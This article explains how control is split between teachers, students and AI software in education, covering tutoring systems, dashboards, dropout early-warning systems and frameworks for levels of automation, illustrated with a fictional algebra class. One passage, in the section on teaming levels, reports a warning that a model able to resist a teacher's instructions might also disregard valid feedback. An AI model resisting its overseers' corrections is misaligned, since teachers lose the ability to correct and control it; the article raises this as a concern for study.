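# Human control and computer automation in AI systems for education: how the balance is drawn and who draws it

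## What do AI systems in education decide, and who could decide instead?

AI systems in education are programs that use AI to teach, assess, advise or sort learners, or to help the people who do. They overlap with learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand or improve learning. Some of these systems have been in classrooms for decades, mostly in mathematics, and chatbots built on large language models joined them after 2022. They now make, or help make, many small decisions that used to belong to a teacher, such as which exercise a student gets next, whether a hint appears, what mark an essay earns and which students are flagged to the school counsellor.

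The software, a person, or both can make any of these decisions. Human control is a person's power to set, change, refuse or reverse what the system does. Computer automation is the share of the work, from gathering data to acting on it, that the system does without a person. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023), a review of 108 papers, treats the two as separate quantities, so a system can have plenty of both. Here, a program "decides" something when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in, which doesn't imply that the program has judgement or intentions.

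### The main kinds of system

An intelligent tutoring system tracks what a student knows and adapts problems, hints and feedback to it. The OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021) sorts these adaptations into three levels. The system chooses feedback within a problem at the step level, the next problem at the task level, and when to leave a topic or which topic follows at the curriculum level. Snappet, which 45% of Dutch primary schools used at the time, adapts at all three levels. MATHia, an American tutoring system for mathematics, has more than 600,000 middle and high school users a year. Much of the public information about how it works comes from its maker, Carnegie Learning, including *Orchestrating Classrooms and Tutoring with Carnegie Learning’s MATHia and LiveLab* (Fancsali, Sandbothe and Ritter, 2023).

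A generative tutor uses a large language model to write its replies instead of choosing from prepared ones. In each reply it decides what to tell the student and how much of the answer to give away, but several people can shape those decisions in advance. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a classroom tool that combined a general model, a standing instruction written by education researchers, and a teacher's prompt for the lesson. Of 1,479 student conversations, 71% stayed fully on the teacher's task, but 38% fell short of the depth of thinking the teacher had aimed for. A "no direct answers" rule in the prompt lowered the rate at which the AI gave final answers by 8.5 percentage points, so such a rule makes final answers less likely but does not prevent them entirely.

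It is also unclear how well generative tutors gauge what a student knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the research, found many studies that rate the quality of the teaching but much less evidence on whether the tutors adapt their help to the individual learner. Many students also use a general-purpose chatbot with no layer that a teacher controls. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) observes that people largely use generative AI beyond the control of any institution.

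Teacher dashboards show data and let the teacher decide how to respond, although the order of the display affects which students the teacher notices first. Early-warning systems work similarly, but over months instead of minutes. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes one that the state's education agency offers free to schools. The system uses attendance, in-school suspensions, credits, grades and recent school transfers to estimate a student's probability of dropping out, then labels the student "at risk" above 0.15 and "extremely at risk" from 0.35. Malaysia's system sends automatic alerts to counsellors, teachers and district officials, according to UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient*.

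Automated scoring assigns or proposes marks, and can replace some or all of the teacher's part in an assessment. Recommenders rank exercises, readings or courses and usually leave the choice to the student. One product often combines several of these functions.

### An algebra class of 28

This section uses the example of a fictional algebra class of 28 students who spend two periods a week on a tutoring system much like MATHia, while their teacher walks around the room with a dashboard on a tablet. Their school also runs an early-warning system like Montana's. Most of the software's behaviour in the example follows the published descriptions. Six decisions come up repeatedly.

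| Decision | Who could make it | What the software has to go on | What people can and cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next problem | Software, teacher or student | Every answer and hint request on this topic; nothing from paper exercises or help at home | The teacher knows what the class did on paper, but cannot follow 28 live records. The student knows what feels hard, and may misjudge it |
| When to hint | Software, student or teacher | Errors and pauses on the current step; not whether a pause means thought or defeat | The student knows which it is. The teacher can often tell, for one student at a time |
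| Whom the teacher should help | Teacher, software (by ranking) or students (by asking) | Recent accuracy and idle time for all 28 at once; not mood, illness or a quarrel at lunch | The teacher picks up some of that, and can overlook a quiet student across the room |
| Whom to pair | Teacher, software or students | Skill estimates and current topic; not who gets on with whom | Teacher and students know who works well together, but not who mastered what ten minutes ago |
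| The grade | Teacher or software, within school policy | Scores inside the program; not discussion or written work elsewhere | The teacher has the whole term's work, and also impressions that may mislead. The student knows how much help went into it |
| The at-risk flag | Software, counsellor, principal or education agency | Attendance, suspensions, credits, grades; not the reasons behind them | Family and student know the reasons. Nobody at the school can compare the student with thousands of past records unaided |

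In MATHia, both the student and the software can decide when to show a hint. Carnegie Learning's *Understanding Mastery and Concept Builder Workspaces in MATHia* describes hints that students request and hints that appear after several errors. A student who keeps requesting hints eventually gets one that contains the answer.

For the third decision, the teacher can use LiveLab, MATHia's dashboard. It marks a student "idle" after five minutes without activity and "monitor" when three or fewer of the last ten actions were correct. A life-preserver icon appears when a statistical model predicts that the student will run out of problems before mastering the topic. Carnegie Learning's *Using LiveLab to Support Students* explains how to bring "at-risk" students to the top of the list. Here "at-risk" refers to progress in the software, unlike the flag in the last row of the table, which concerns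 dropping out of school.

A log shows the same five idle minutes whether a student has given up or is working the problem out on paper. Teachers and parents may also know of trouble at home that affects a student's work, and *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education*, by Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, suggests that future systems let them enter this information. AI systems can also lack more ordinary knowledge. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*, from December 2026, reports on seven middle school mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to write word problems around their students' interests and kept having to fix the results. A problem about a specific video game worked, but one about video games in general did not.

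Leaving the third decision to the students has a drawback too, because some who need help may not ask for it. Fancsali and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16,905 university-level users of MATHia's predecessor, who could open a chat with a human tutor whenever they wanted. More than 80% never did, and 2.1% accounted for 55.4% of the total chat time. Some of those who never opened a chat surely didn't need help, but it is hard to believe that was true of all of them.

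### How a tutoring system estimates what a student knows

Several decisions in the algebra class depend on the estimated probability that the student has mastered each skill. MATHia estimates this probability with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s. The model assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. The software cannot observe which, so it updates the probability after each answer. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists the probabilities needed for the update: the chance that the student had the skill at the start, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite having the skill) and the chance of a lucky guess. Some versions add a chance of forgetting.

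*BEAGLE* (2026), a paper on simulated learners, takes standard values for these from earlier work: 0.10 for the start, 0.25 for learning, 0.05 for a slip and 0.20 for a guess. Suppose a student in the algebra class solves her first equation of a new type. She may have had the skill and not slipped, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Or she may have lacked the skill and guessed, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.275, so the probability that she had the skill is 0.095 ÷ 0.275, or about 0.35. The model then adds a quarter of the remaining 0.65 to allow for what she learned from the problem, which brings its estimate to 0.51 before the second problem.

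A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.87, and a third raises it to 0.98. An error on the third problem would instead lower it to 0.48. Even an error on the first problem would raise the estimate, from 0.10 to 0.26, because the model adds some learning for every attempt.

MATHia's cutoff for mastery is 0.95, so three correct answers in a row would be enough here. With a cutoff of 0.80, two would be enough. The arithmetic doesn't determine the cutoff, and the same cutoff can have quite different effects when the model changes. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied a cutoff of 0.80 to records from American middle school mathematics, counting one student's work on one skill as a case. Students reached the cutoff in 89% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 11% under a neural network model, partly because the neural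 network estimates the chance of a correct next answer rather than mastery. A company that upgraded its model but kept the same cutoff could hold back most of a class without anyone deciding to.

The estimate also depends on the quality of the answers, and one copied from a neighbour counts as much as an honest one. Ritter and Fancsali warn in *MATHia X*, a description of the 2016 version, that estimates can be highly inaccurate where a class uses the software irregularly, since students learn and forget between sessions. They also describe a limit, often 25 problems, after which the system moves a student on with or without mastery. This happened in about 12% of sections.

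### Doing, deciding and answering for a decision

The 25-problem limit helps to separate three roles that people often confuse: doing a task, deciding, and answering for the decision. The party that decides settles which result takes effect, and may not be the one that did the task. Whoever has the standing to make that result final holds decision authority. Answering for the decision means explaining it to the people it affects and correcting it if it was wrong. Software can do the task and, in the thin sense given earlier, decide, but it cannot answer for the decision.

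The software counts the problems each student in the algebra class works and, when a student reaches the limit, moves her on under a rule its designers wrote. The teacher plays no part in this. Yet the reasoning behind the limit is that the program's way of teaching the topic has failed for this student, and Ritter and Fancsali make the teacher responsible for providing another way.

In a British classroom trial, LearnLM, a Google language model tuned for teaching, drafted messages to students, and human tutors decided whether to send them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors approved the vast majority without edits. Because the tutors made the decision, a parent unhappy with a message would presumably complain to the tutor or the school. The grade in the algebra class could work the same way. A teacher who accepts a mark the software proposes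 has decided it and will have to defend it, even if they would have given a different one themselves. Data-protection and AI laws can add further duties.

### Formal and effective control

An approval rate that high could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors had stopped reading closely. The difference matters because a person can have formal control over a decision without effective control. A person has formal control when the system offers a way to change a decision, such as a button, a setting or an approval step. Effective control also requires the time to use it, the information to use it well, and the standing to use it without being overruled or penalised.

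The algebra teacher has formal control over what each student works on, because MATHia lets teachers manually move a student to another point in the curriculum. The first obstacle to using that control is time. If each student in a class of 28 finishes a problem every three minutes, the system selects 420 problems in a 45-minute period, or about one every six seconds. A teacher who did nothing else would have 96 seconds per student. The teacher cannot check every selection, so any control must come from rules set beforehand or from attention to a few exceptions.

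Teachers also have incomplete information. LiveLab shows them an estimate for every skill, but as of 2023 it could not replay a student's work step by step, one of the features users requested most. Teachers may also lack the standing to decide alone, since whoever sets the class schedule can partly determine when a student moves ahead. Holstein and colleagues note that teachers under outside pressure to keep the class on schedule often push slower students ahead, sometimes knowing that this may harm their learning. Ritter and Fancsali report that catching up with the class is the most common reason for moving a student by hand, and they link such moves to higher error rates afterwards.

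People can also have effective control when the software has no setting for it. The algebra teacher can ignore the life-preserver icon, or tell two students to close their laptops and work together. Montana's principals choose whether to use the early-warning system and how often to upload data, and in many schools they also choose which kinds of help come first. They do not choose the formula or the 0.15 cutoff. Their control matters because the flags are often wrong. Clausen and colleagues cite an estimate that between a fifth and a third of the students whom such systems flag graduate without any extra help. A principal who has time to ask about each flagged student can catch some of these errors.

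Every decision in the table raises the questions of where to draw the line between human control and automation, and who draws it. The right place for the line may well differ between a hint and a grade. In the algebra class, people in the room set hardly any of the lines. The 0.95 cutoff comes from researchers in the 1990s, the 25 problems and the five idle minutes from a company, and the 0.15 from a state agency. Alfredo and colleagues found that the people who use such systems had limited involvement in designing them, and recommended that users, especially students, take an active part in setting the balance.

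## How can the division of control be described?

To describe how people and software divide control, some researchers give a system a level on a scale, some place it on a chart with two axes, and others list what each party contributes. These methods produce quite different descriptions of the algebra class.

### Four stages and ten levels

The scales come from engineering. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines, Sheridan and Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, combined ten such levels with four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They pointed out that automation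 changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists the ten levels. The table applies them to one decision in the algebra class, choosing a partner for a student who has finished early.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a partner for one student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The teacher picks someone unaided |
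| 2 | Offers every option | The tablet lists the other 27 students |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tablet lists three students |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tablet names one student |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software pairs the two when the teacher taps "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software pairs them after 30 seconds unless the teacher taps "no" |
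| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The software pairs them and notifies the teacher |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The teacher can look the pairing up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software notifies the teacher only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The teacher gets no notice and cannot undo the pairing |

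The ranking mixes different kinds of change. Between levels 2 and 4, the list of options gets shorter, but the teacher still chooses. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the teacher finds out afterwards. For a teacher walking around a room of 28 students, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because if the teacher is busy and doesn't respond, the student stays on her own at level 5 but gets a partner at level 6.

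Each of the four stages of a decision can have its own level. When the algebra teacher decides whom to help, the software has already collected and analysed the class's answers without asking anyone, and the teacher can look at the results, so the first two stages are at roughly level 8. The dashboard then marks a few students, which is level 3 for deciding, and the teacher walks over to one of them, which is level 1 for acting. When the software chooses the next problem, it handles all four stages itself. In the early-warning system, people at the school control part of the first stage and all of the last, and a formula handles the stages in between.

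Describing the division of control with a single number for all of this software would hide the differences between systems, but many designs involve people at only one stage. Ziadeh and Knoche found that many systems, including some for identifying students who need help, automate the whole analysis and leave the user to accept or reject a recommendation. None of the studies of these systems had asked users whether they wanted the work divided that way.

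The levels also assume one person and one computer. If a teacher approves a pairing with a tap, the decision is at level 5 for the teacher but effectively level 7 for the two students, who had no say in it. A requested hint is also hard to place, because the student decides whether to have one and the software decides what it contains. A level also doesn't show whether a person has effective control, since the tutors who approved LearnLM's drafts worked at level 5 however closely they read them.

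Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also have doubts about the scale. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A classroom is surely complex in this sense, so it seems safer to use the levels as terms for describing how control is divided than to use them to predict what a teacher will do.

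### Molenaar's six levels

The car industry has a shorter scale, from 0 for a car with no automation to 5 for one that drives itself everywhere. In the OECD chapter on personalised learning, the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted it to schools.

| Level | The software's part | The teacher's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Organises nothing | Full control | A lesson without learning software |
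| 1. Teacher assistance | Supplies materials and information | Controls and monitors everything | A teacher dashboard |
| 2. Partial automation | Takes over specific tasks | Controls most tasks and monitors the software throughout | Snappet |
| 3. Conditional automation | Takes over a broader set of tasks and notifies the teacher at critical moments | Monitors, and steps in when notified | Cognitive Tutor, from which MATHia developed |
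| 4. High automation | Runs the learning within one subject area | Steps in only in exceptional cases | MathSpring, a tutoring system that guides learners in choosing goals |
| 5. Full automation | Runs the learning in all subjects and situations | None | No full example; Molenaar suggests that the language software Alelo could develop this way |

Level 0 was standard in most OECD countries until about 2006, and level 1 was standard when the chapter came out in 2021. Molenaar doubts that schools should move up to full automation, and notes that it may never suit education.

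Her scale separates control from monitoring. At level 2, the software chooses the problems but the teacher still has to monitor it, so the teacher gives up some control but saves only some of the time. The need to monitor disappears only at level 4.

In her account, how far automation can go depends on a cycle of detecting, diagnosing and acting. Software detects what students do, usually from logs of their answers, though researchers also use eye movements, heart rate and recordings of speech. It diagnoses what students know and, increasingly, how motivated or frustrated they are. Then it acts, for example by choosing a problem. Diagnosis has advanced most in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where problems are well specified and have clear answers.

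This cycle resembles the four stages, except that it combines deciding and acting into one step. That matters little for hints but a great deal for grades, because a teacher may want to intervene after the software proposes a mark and before the student sees it.

While the tutoring system is running, the algebra class closely fits level 3, and the life-preserver icon serves as the notification. If the teacher stops everyone for ten minutes to explain a common mistake at the whiteboard, the class drops to level 1 or 0 during that time. A school leader could learn from the level alone that a teacher has to be in the room and paying attention.

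It is less clear that a product can have a level. Snappet and Cognitive Tutor adapt in much the same ways, yet they illustrate different levels. The difference may lie partly in how much a particular teacher hands over. The scale also describes how control passes between the teacher and the software, which leaves out the student's share. MathSpring is at level 4 because the teacher has almost nothing to do, although its learners help choose their own goals. Anyone who read "high automation" as "low human control" would overlook the learners' role.

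### Control and automation as separate dimensions

On both scales, each step up in automation takes control away from a person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that this trade-off is unnecessary, though he had once presented it in a textbook himself. He instead charts automation on one axis and human control on the other. A mousetrap is low on both. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to intervene in a crash, while a piano has low automation and high human control. A phone camera is high on both, the combination Shneiderman considers best for most complex tasks.

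The chart also has danger zones at its edges. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates the framework, calls the two kinds of failure over-automation and over-control. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of over-automation, because it had an automatic flight-control system that the manual did not mention and that pilots were not trained to override. An algebra teacher who insisted on choosing all 420 problems by hand would be an example of over-control.

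Alfredo and colleagues apply the chart to education. In their version, people with high control use their expertise to make informed decisions and act on them, while people with low control receive information but can change little. The level of automation depends on how complex the algorithms are and how many of the four stages they cover. Combining the levels of control and automation gives four quadrants.

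| Quadrant | What it contains | Published example | In the algebra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low control, low automation | Output that people can read but not change | Resources in a learning management system | A worksheet that every student downloads |
| High control, low automation | Tools that people configure and operate themselves | A dashboard whose charts users set up | The teacher's own spreadsheet of quiz marks |
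| Low control, high automation | Algorithms that decide and act with minimal user control | Automated grading | The choice of the next problem, as the student experiences it |
| High control, high automation | Algorithms that assist while people decide | A teaching assistant program that helps run the lesson | The dashboard that marks students who may need help |

The quadrants show, as the scales cannot, that a worksheet and an automatic grader can give a student equally little control. But the definitions make some systems hard to classify. Alfredo and colleagues count a system that follows fixed rules as low in automation. The 25-problem limit in the algebra class is a fixed rule, yet it moves a student on without anyone's help, which puts it at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. Two careful people could classify it differently, depending on whether they considered how sophisticated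 the software is or how much it does alone.

Human control is also hard to define and measure. Alfredo and colleagues link it closely to the sense of agency, a person's feeling of being in control of their actions and the results. But people can feel in control when they have little actual control. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they mistakenly believe its output reflects their own knowledge or input. A teacher who has adjusted a dashboard's settings might well feel responsible for a ranking that those settings barely changed. Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy have not yet been developed, so for now "high" and "low" are matters of judgement.

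### Can both be high for the same decision?

Shneiderman's examples suggest that whether a design can be high on both human control and automation depends on what counts as one decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* compares four designs for giving pain medicine to hospital patients. In the design with high control and low automation, the patient squeezes a trigger that controls the size, frequency and total amount of the doses, within fixed safety limits. In the design that is high on both, the patient still squeezes the trigger to request a dose, but sensors and machine learning determine the appropriate amount. The pump as a whole is high on both dimensions. For the size of the dose, however, the patient seems to have lost some control in exchange for automation, as in the old trade-off.

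The camera supports the claim better. Its software sets the focus automatically, but a user who sees it focus on a bush can tap the person behind the bush on the screen instead. Both the software and the user can therefore control where the camera focuses. This works because the user sees the proposed focus before taking the picture, can correct it with one tap, and has only one picture to think about.

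The algebra teacher's dashboard combines high automation with high human control in another way, by assigning them to different stages of the same decision. Software does nearly all the early work of gathering and analysing data, and the teacher then decides whom to help.

Each time a stage runs, only one result can take effect, so human control and automation can both be high only in the sense that the software acts by default and a person can easily replace its result. With 420 selections in a period, the teacher cannot have this kind of control over the next problem. A student could, because she sees only her own problems and knows whether they feel too easy. A "swap this problem" button would give her much the same control as the camera user has, although she might use it to avoid whatever she finds hard.

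The software could instead give teachers control by letting them change the 0.95 cutoff for mastery. One choice before the lesson would then affect every student's progress, though the teacher would control a policy and not any particular problem.

Shneiderman's claim therefore holds fairly easily for whole systems and for decisions that people and software can split into stages. It holds for a single action only when somebody has the time and information to override it. Education researchers who adopt the claim tend to rely on the version about whole systems and staged decisions. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, recommend that teachers who use generative AI combine high automation with high oversight and keep control of consequential decisions. A teacher could follow this advice by letting a chatbot draft practice questions and setting the grades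 without it.

Even where control and automation are separate in principle, they are connected in practice because time is short. Ziadeh and Knoche note that the more control a system provides, the more work its users have to do. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), a paper on tools for pairing students, warns that too many control options can disrupt a live lesson. If the algebra teacher had to approve every hint, students would have to wait for hints, even though giving them is one of the things the software does best.

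### How people and software extend each other

Holstein and colleagues describe what people and AI systems can do for each other, whereas scales and quadrants measure amounts of control. They treat adaptive teaching as a cycle in which a person or an AI system perceives a situation and responds to it in pursuit of a goal. People and AI systems can each extend the other's goals, perception, actions and decisions.

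Goals come first because designers build their own goals into software. A tutoring system may be designed to have students master each skill, while the algebra teacher also needs the whole class to finish the unit by Friday. If the teacher could enter that deadline into the software, she would be shaping its goal. The software could also affect her goal, such as by showing which skills a student would lack if the class moved on now. In 2020, Holstein and colleagues found little research on either possibility.

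Perception includes what a party can sense, where it directs attention and how it interprets what it notices. The dashboard lets the teacher see recent work by all 28 students, and the software could ask a student how sure she feels about a skill. Influence over interpretation is the easiest to miss. If a dashboard shows "nine hint requests", the teacher has to work out what they mean, whereas the label "help abuse" is already an interpretation, which the teacher may be unable to correct.

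People and software can extend each other's actions and decisions. For actions, people can write hints for the software to deliver, and the software can find a useful example while the teacher sits with a student. For decisions, the software might suggest how to help a struggling pair of students, and the teacher might replace a problem that the software selected.

The framework distinguishes help that lasts only while the tool is on from help that produces learning. If the dashboard has taught the algebra teacher to notice quiet students, the teacher will still notice them when the dashboard is off.

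This account is good for finding places where a person could contribute but currently can't. It is much weaker on who has the authority to decide. If a teacher wants a student to move on but the mastery rule holds the student back, the framework identifies a conflict between goals but has no rule for settling it. If the software collects the teacher's advice and then doesn't use it, the teacher has extended the software's perception without gaining any control.

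### Four areas of student control

So far, the person in control has usually been the teacher. In *Multidimensional student agency in learning with AI* (2025), Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima argue that a student's control over learning with AI has four areas. They describe both ends of each area in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (2026).

Content control covers what a student works on and how much of it. It ranges from the student choosing problems, perhaps ones she has already practised, to the AI assigning a difficult one based on its estimate of her mastery. Help and feedback control covers assistance, which she can request or the system can offer after repeated errors. Data control covers what she shares about her learning and with whom. Co-orchestration control covers how much she works with classmates and with which ones.

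In the algebra class, students have almost no control over content, and they and the software share control over help. Students have no control over data, so a student cannot stop the teacher's tablet from showing that they were idle for five minutes. A single rating of "low student control" would be roughly right on average but would understate students' control over hints.

Vincoli and colleagues interviewed 16 students at German secondary schools, who also wanted different amounts of control in different areas. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) added interviews with 15 teachers, whose views often differed from the students'.

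Data control includes a decision that the four stages leave out, which is whether the software may acquire information at all and who else may see it. The first stage covers only how automatically the software acquires it. Somebody made this decision when the school adopted the software, so nobody in the algebra class makes it during the lesson.

However, each of the four areas is a scale from control by the student to control by the AI, which leaves out control by the teacher. In the algebra class, the teacher usually chooses each student's partner, and that choice does not fit on the scale. More control for the teacher also does not have to mean less for the student. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) cites research in which both had a high degree of control. For example, the algebra teacher might pick three topics that all need review and let each student choose among them.

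### Five levels of teaming

Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, find the existing schemes too static or too focused on dividing tasks. They argue that Molenaar's levels barely account for how teachers develop by working with AI, or how the AI changes in response. Their own five levels describe what teachers and AI exchange.

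At the transactional level, the teacher makes a request and the AI carries it out, as when the algebra teacher has a worksheet translated into Spanish. At the situational level, the AI supplies information about the class, as the dashboard does, and the teacher decides what to do. Operational teaming adds a longer-term goal. For example, the teacher might ask for practice on fractions before Friday's quiz and let the software spread it over the week.

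At the praxical level, the teacher and the AI adjust to each other over repeated exchanges. For example, the teacher edits the AI's draft feedback, and later drafts reflect the edits. Synergistic teaming also requires the AI to challenge the teacher. If the teacher wanted to move a struggling student ahead, the software might warn that the student still makes errors with negative numbers. The teacher might answer that the student would otherwise miss the group project, and the two would look for a plan that addressed both problems.

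Cukurova and colleagues reviewed research on AI tools for teachers and placed 14% of the generative tools at the transactional level, 23% at the situational, 67% at the operational and 2% at the praxical. (The total exceeds 100%, presumably because some tools fit more than one level.) They found no synergistic tools. They also caution that a higher level doesn't guarantee better teaching. Some tasks, such as translating a worksheet, don't require debate.

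These levels show whether a teacher's corrections have a lasting effect. A teacher could override a system's choice of problem a hundred times and still get the same kind of choice the next day. That system would have the same rating on the ten-level scale as one that had learned from the first few overrides.

Students hardly appear in the scheme, and the synergistic level does not specify who decides when the teacher and the AI disagree. Cukurova and colleagues describe a negotiation that continues until the two agree. They may not agree within a 45-minute period, and then one of them has to prevail. The chapter warns that a model able to resist a teacher's instructions might also disregard valid feedback. A school that wanted such software would have to settle beforehand who makes the final decision.

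### What a full description must state

Together, the frameworks suggest that a full description needs to state which decision and stage it covers, which person has control, and whether that person acts before, during or after the system. Holstein and colleagues' framework includes timing, which can considerably change what control means.

Suppose software proposes grades for an algebra class of 28. A teacher who writes the marking rules beforehand influences every grade, but may not foresee an unusual answer. A teacher who approves each mark before it is released can catch that answer, provided they have time to read the work. A teacher who reopens marks only after complaints will mostly help students who notice a mistake and are willing to report it. "The teacher controls the grade" fairly describes all three arrangements, so it does not distinguish between them.

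The next table fills in these details for four decisions in the algebra class.

| Decision | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next problem | Researchers and the company set the model and the 0.95 cutoff | Software gathers answers, analyses them, decides and acts | The teacher can move the student to another part of the curriculum |
| When to hint | The company's designers write the hints and set how many errors trigger one | The student or the software decides; the software acts | The teacher can go over the step with the student |
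| Whom to help | The company sets the rules for marking students | Software gathers and analyses; the teacher decides and acts | The teacher can return to students they missed |
| At-risk flag | The state agency sets the formula and the 0.15 cutoff; the principal decides when to upload data | Software analyses the data and applies the label | School staff decide whether to offer help, and which kind |

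The teacher has some control over the next problem, but only in the last column. A student may spend half the period in the wrong place before the teacher notices and moves her.

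## What criteria decide which decisions to automate?

Scales and quadrants describe how people and software divide control, but not whether they divide it well. Researchers, regulators and teachers repeatedly use seven criteria to judge that: whether a person or the software is more accurate; how much a mistake matters and whether anyone can undo it; what only people in the room know; how quickly the decision has to be made; whether similar students get similar treatment; who can explain the decision and answer for it; and whether students should learn to make the decision themselves.

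### Accuracy and stakes

The simplest rule is to give each decision to the person or system that gets it right more often. In the algebra class, the software is more likely to detect that a student made the same sign error in four of her last six problems, because it has a record of all six and the teacher may have seen only one.

This rule only works if there is a correct answer to compare with. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) point out in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* that lesson plans and feedback comments have no such answer. Their quality depends on the curriculum and on the particular students.

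Even with a clear outcome, an accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 students will drop out. A program that flags nobody is right about 90 students. A program that flags 25 students, including 9 of the 10 who will drop out, is right about only 83, because it raises 16 false alarms and misses one dropout. Most schools would still prefer the second program, since they consider a missed dropout worse than an unnecessary conversation.

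The comparison can also go out of date once the software is in use because, as Parasuraman and colleagues observed, automation changes what people do. A teacher whose tablet suggests whom to help may scan the room less, so a measurement of how well teachers without tablets notice struggling students may no longer apply.

The case for automation is stronger when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use a version of this criterion, distinguishing formative assessment, which helps a student improve during a course, from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. Software that determines final grades would be classified as "high-risk", but software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises would not.

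However, small mistakes add up. At 15 problems a period and two periods a week, each student in the algebra class works about 1,080 problems in a 36-week year. If one in ten is too easy, a student loses only three minutes on each and would hardly complain about it, but over the year she loses more than five hours, or about seven lessons.

The stakes also depend on what people do with the output. One example in the draft guidelines is a learning assistant that reports on each student's progress at the end of a unit. The reports are meant to help students improve, but the teacher also uses them when setting grades, so the Commission classifies the assistant as high-risk.

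### Knowledge, time and consistency

An algebra teacher may know that a student's father is in hospital, while the software only has a record that the student had a slow week. Han (2026) argues in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* that tasks which look separable get much of their value from a teacher's continual interpretation of learners, situations and relationships. This argument seems more convincing for encouraging a student who wants to give up than for checking whether *x* = 4.

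Other people can rarely check this kind of knowledge. A teacher who is sure that a student is lazy may be wrong, and the student may never find out that this belief affected a decision about her.

Speed and workload are the most practical reasons to automate. Software can respond within seconds to any of 28 students, but somebody may have to check what it produces, which uses up some of the time saved. The teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed in Punjab, Pakistan, needed time and subject knowledge to do this checking, and private schools supported it better than government schools did. One government-school teacher had classes of 50 to 70 pupils, while a private-school teacher had 6 to 12. The teachers with the most to gain from automation may therefore have the least time to catch its mistakes. A shortage of time is also a reason to automate something, but it doesn't determine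 which decisions to automate.

Consistency matters most in grading. A tired teacher may mark the last of 28 tests more harshly than the first. A fixed scoring rule gives the same answer the same mark every time, although a generative model may not. Software can also make a teacher's own grading more consistent. The Commission's draft describes a tool that compares teachers' marks with their past grading patterns and reports unusual ones to a human assessor, who decides whether anything is wrong.

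But identical treatment can be unfair. A long word problem tests a student with dyslexia on reading as well as algebra. Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a biased scoring rule affects every class that uses it, not only the classes of one biased teacher.

### Answering for decisions and learning to make them

People have good reason not to automate decisions that someone is likely to question. A student with a low mark, for example, can ask the teacher for the reasons and dispute them. Farooq and colleagues note that even when AI drafts a comment, a misreading of a struggling student becomes the teacher's error once the comment reaches the class.

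Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. A teacher who signs off on a mark from a model they cannot inspect takes on the blame for that mark without much control over it. Control can also be a burden. Alfredo and colleagues describe a classroom study in which teachers felt responsible for decisions they had made with an AI system's help, and suggest that this sense of responsibility may add to their work.

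Some decisions are worth leaving to students, even when software would make them more accurately, because students learn from making them. These include choosing a method, noticing that an answer is implausible and recognising when to ask for help. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) reports experiments in which students learned more when they engaged constructively with generative AI, but could learn less when they took its output at face value. According to the report, PISA 2025, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, confirmed this.

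However, students who practice making decisions have less time for the subject itself, and a beginner may choose so badly that she learns little about the subject or about making decisions. Finding out how much choice helps requires experiments.

### Safety, reliability and trustworthiness

A school can trade the seven criteria against each other, for example by accepting slightly less accurate hints to get them sooner, but safety, reliability and trustworthiness are better understood as conditions that any division of control has to meet. If the algebra teacher's dashboard showed every student's family circumstances to the whole class, saving ten minutes a lesson would not make up for it.

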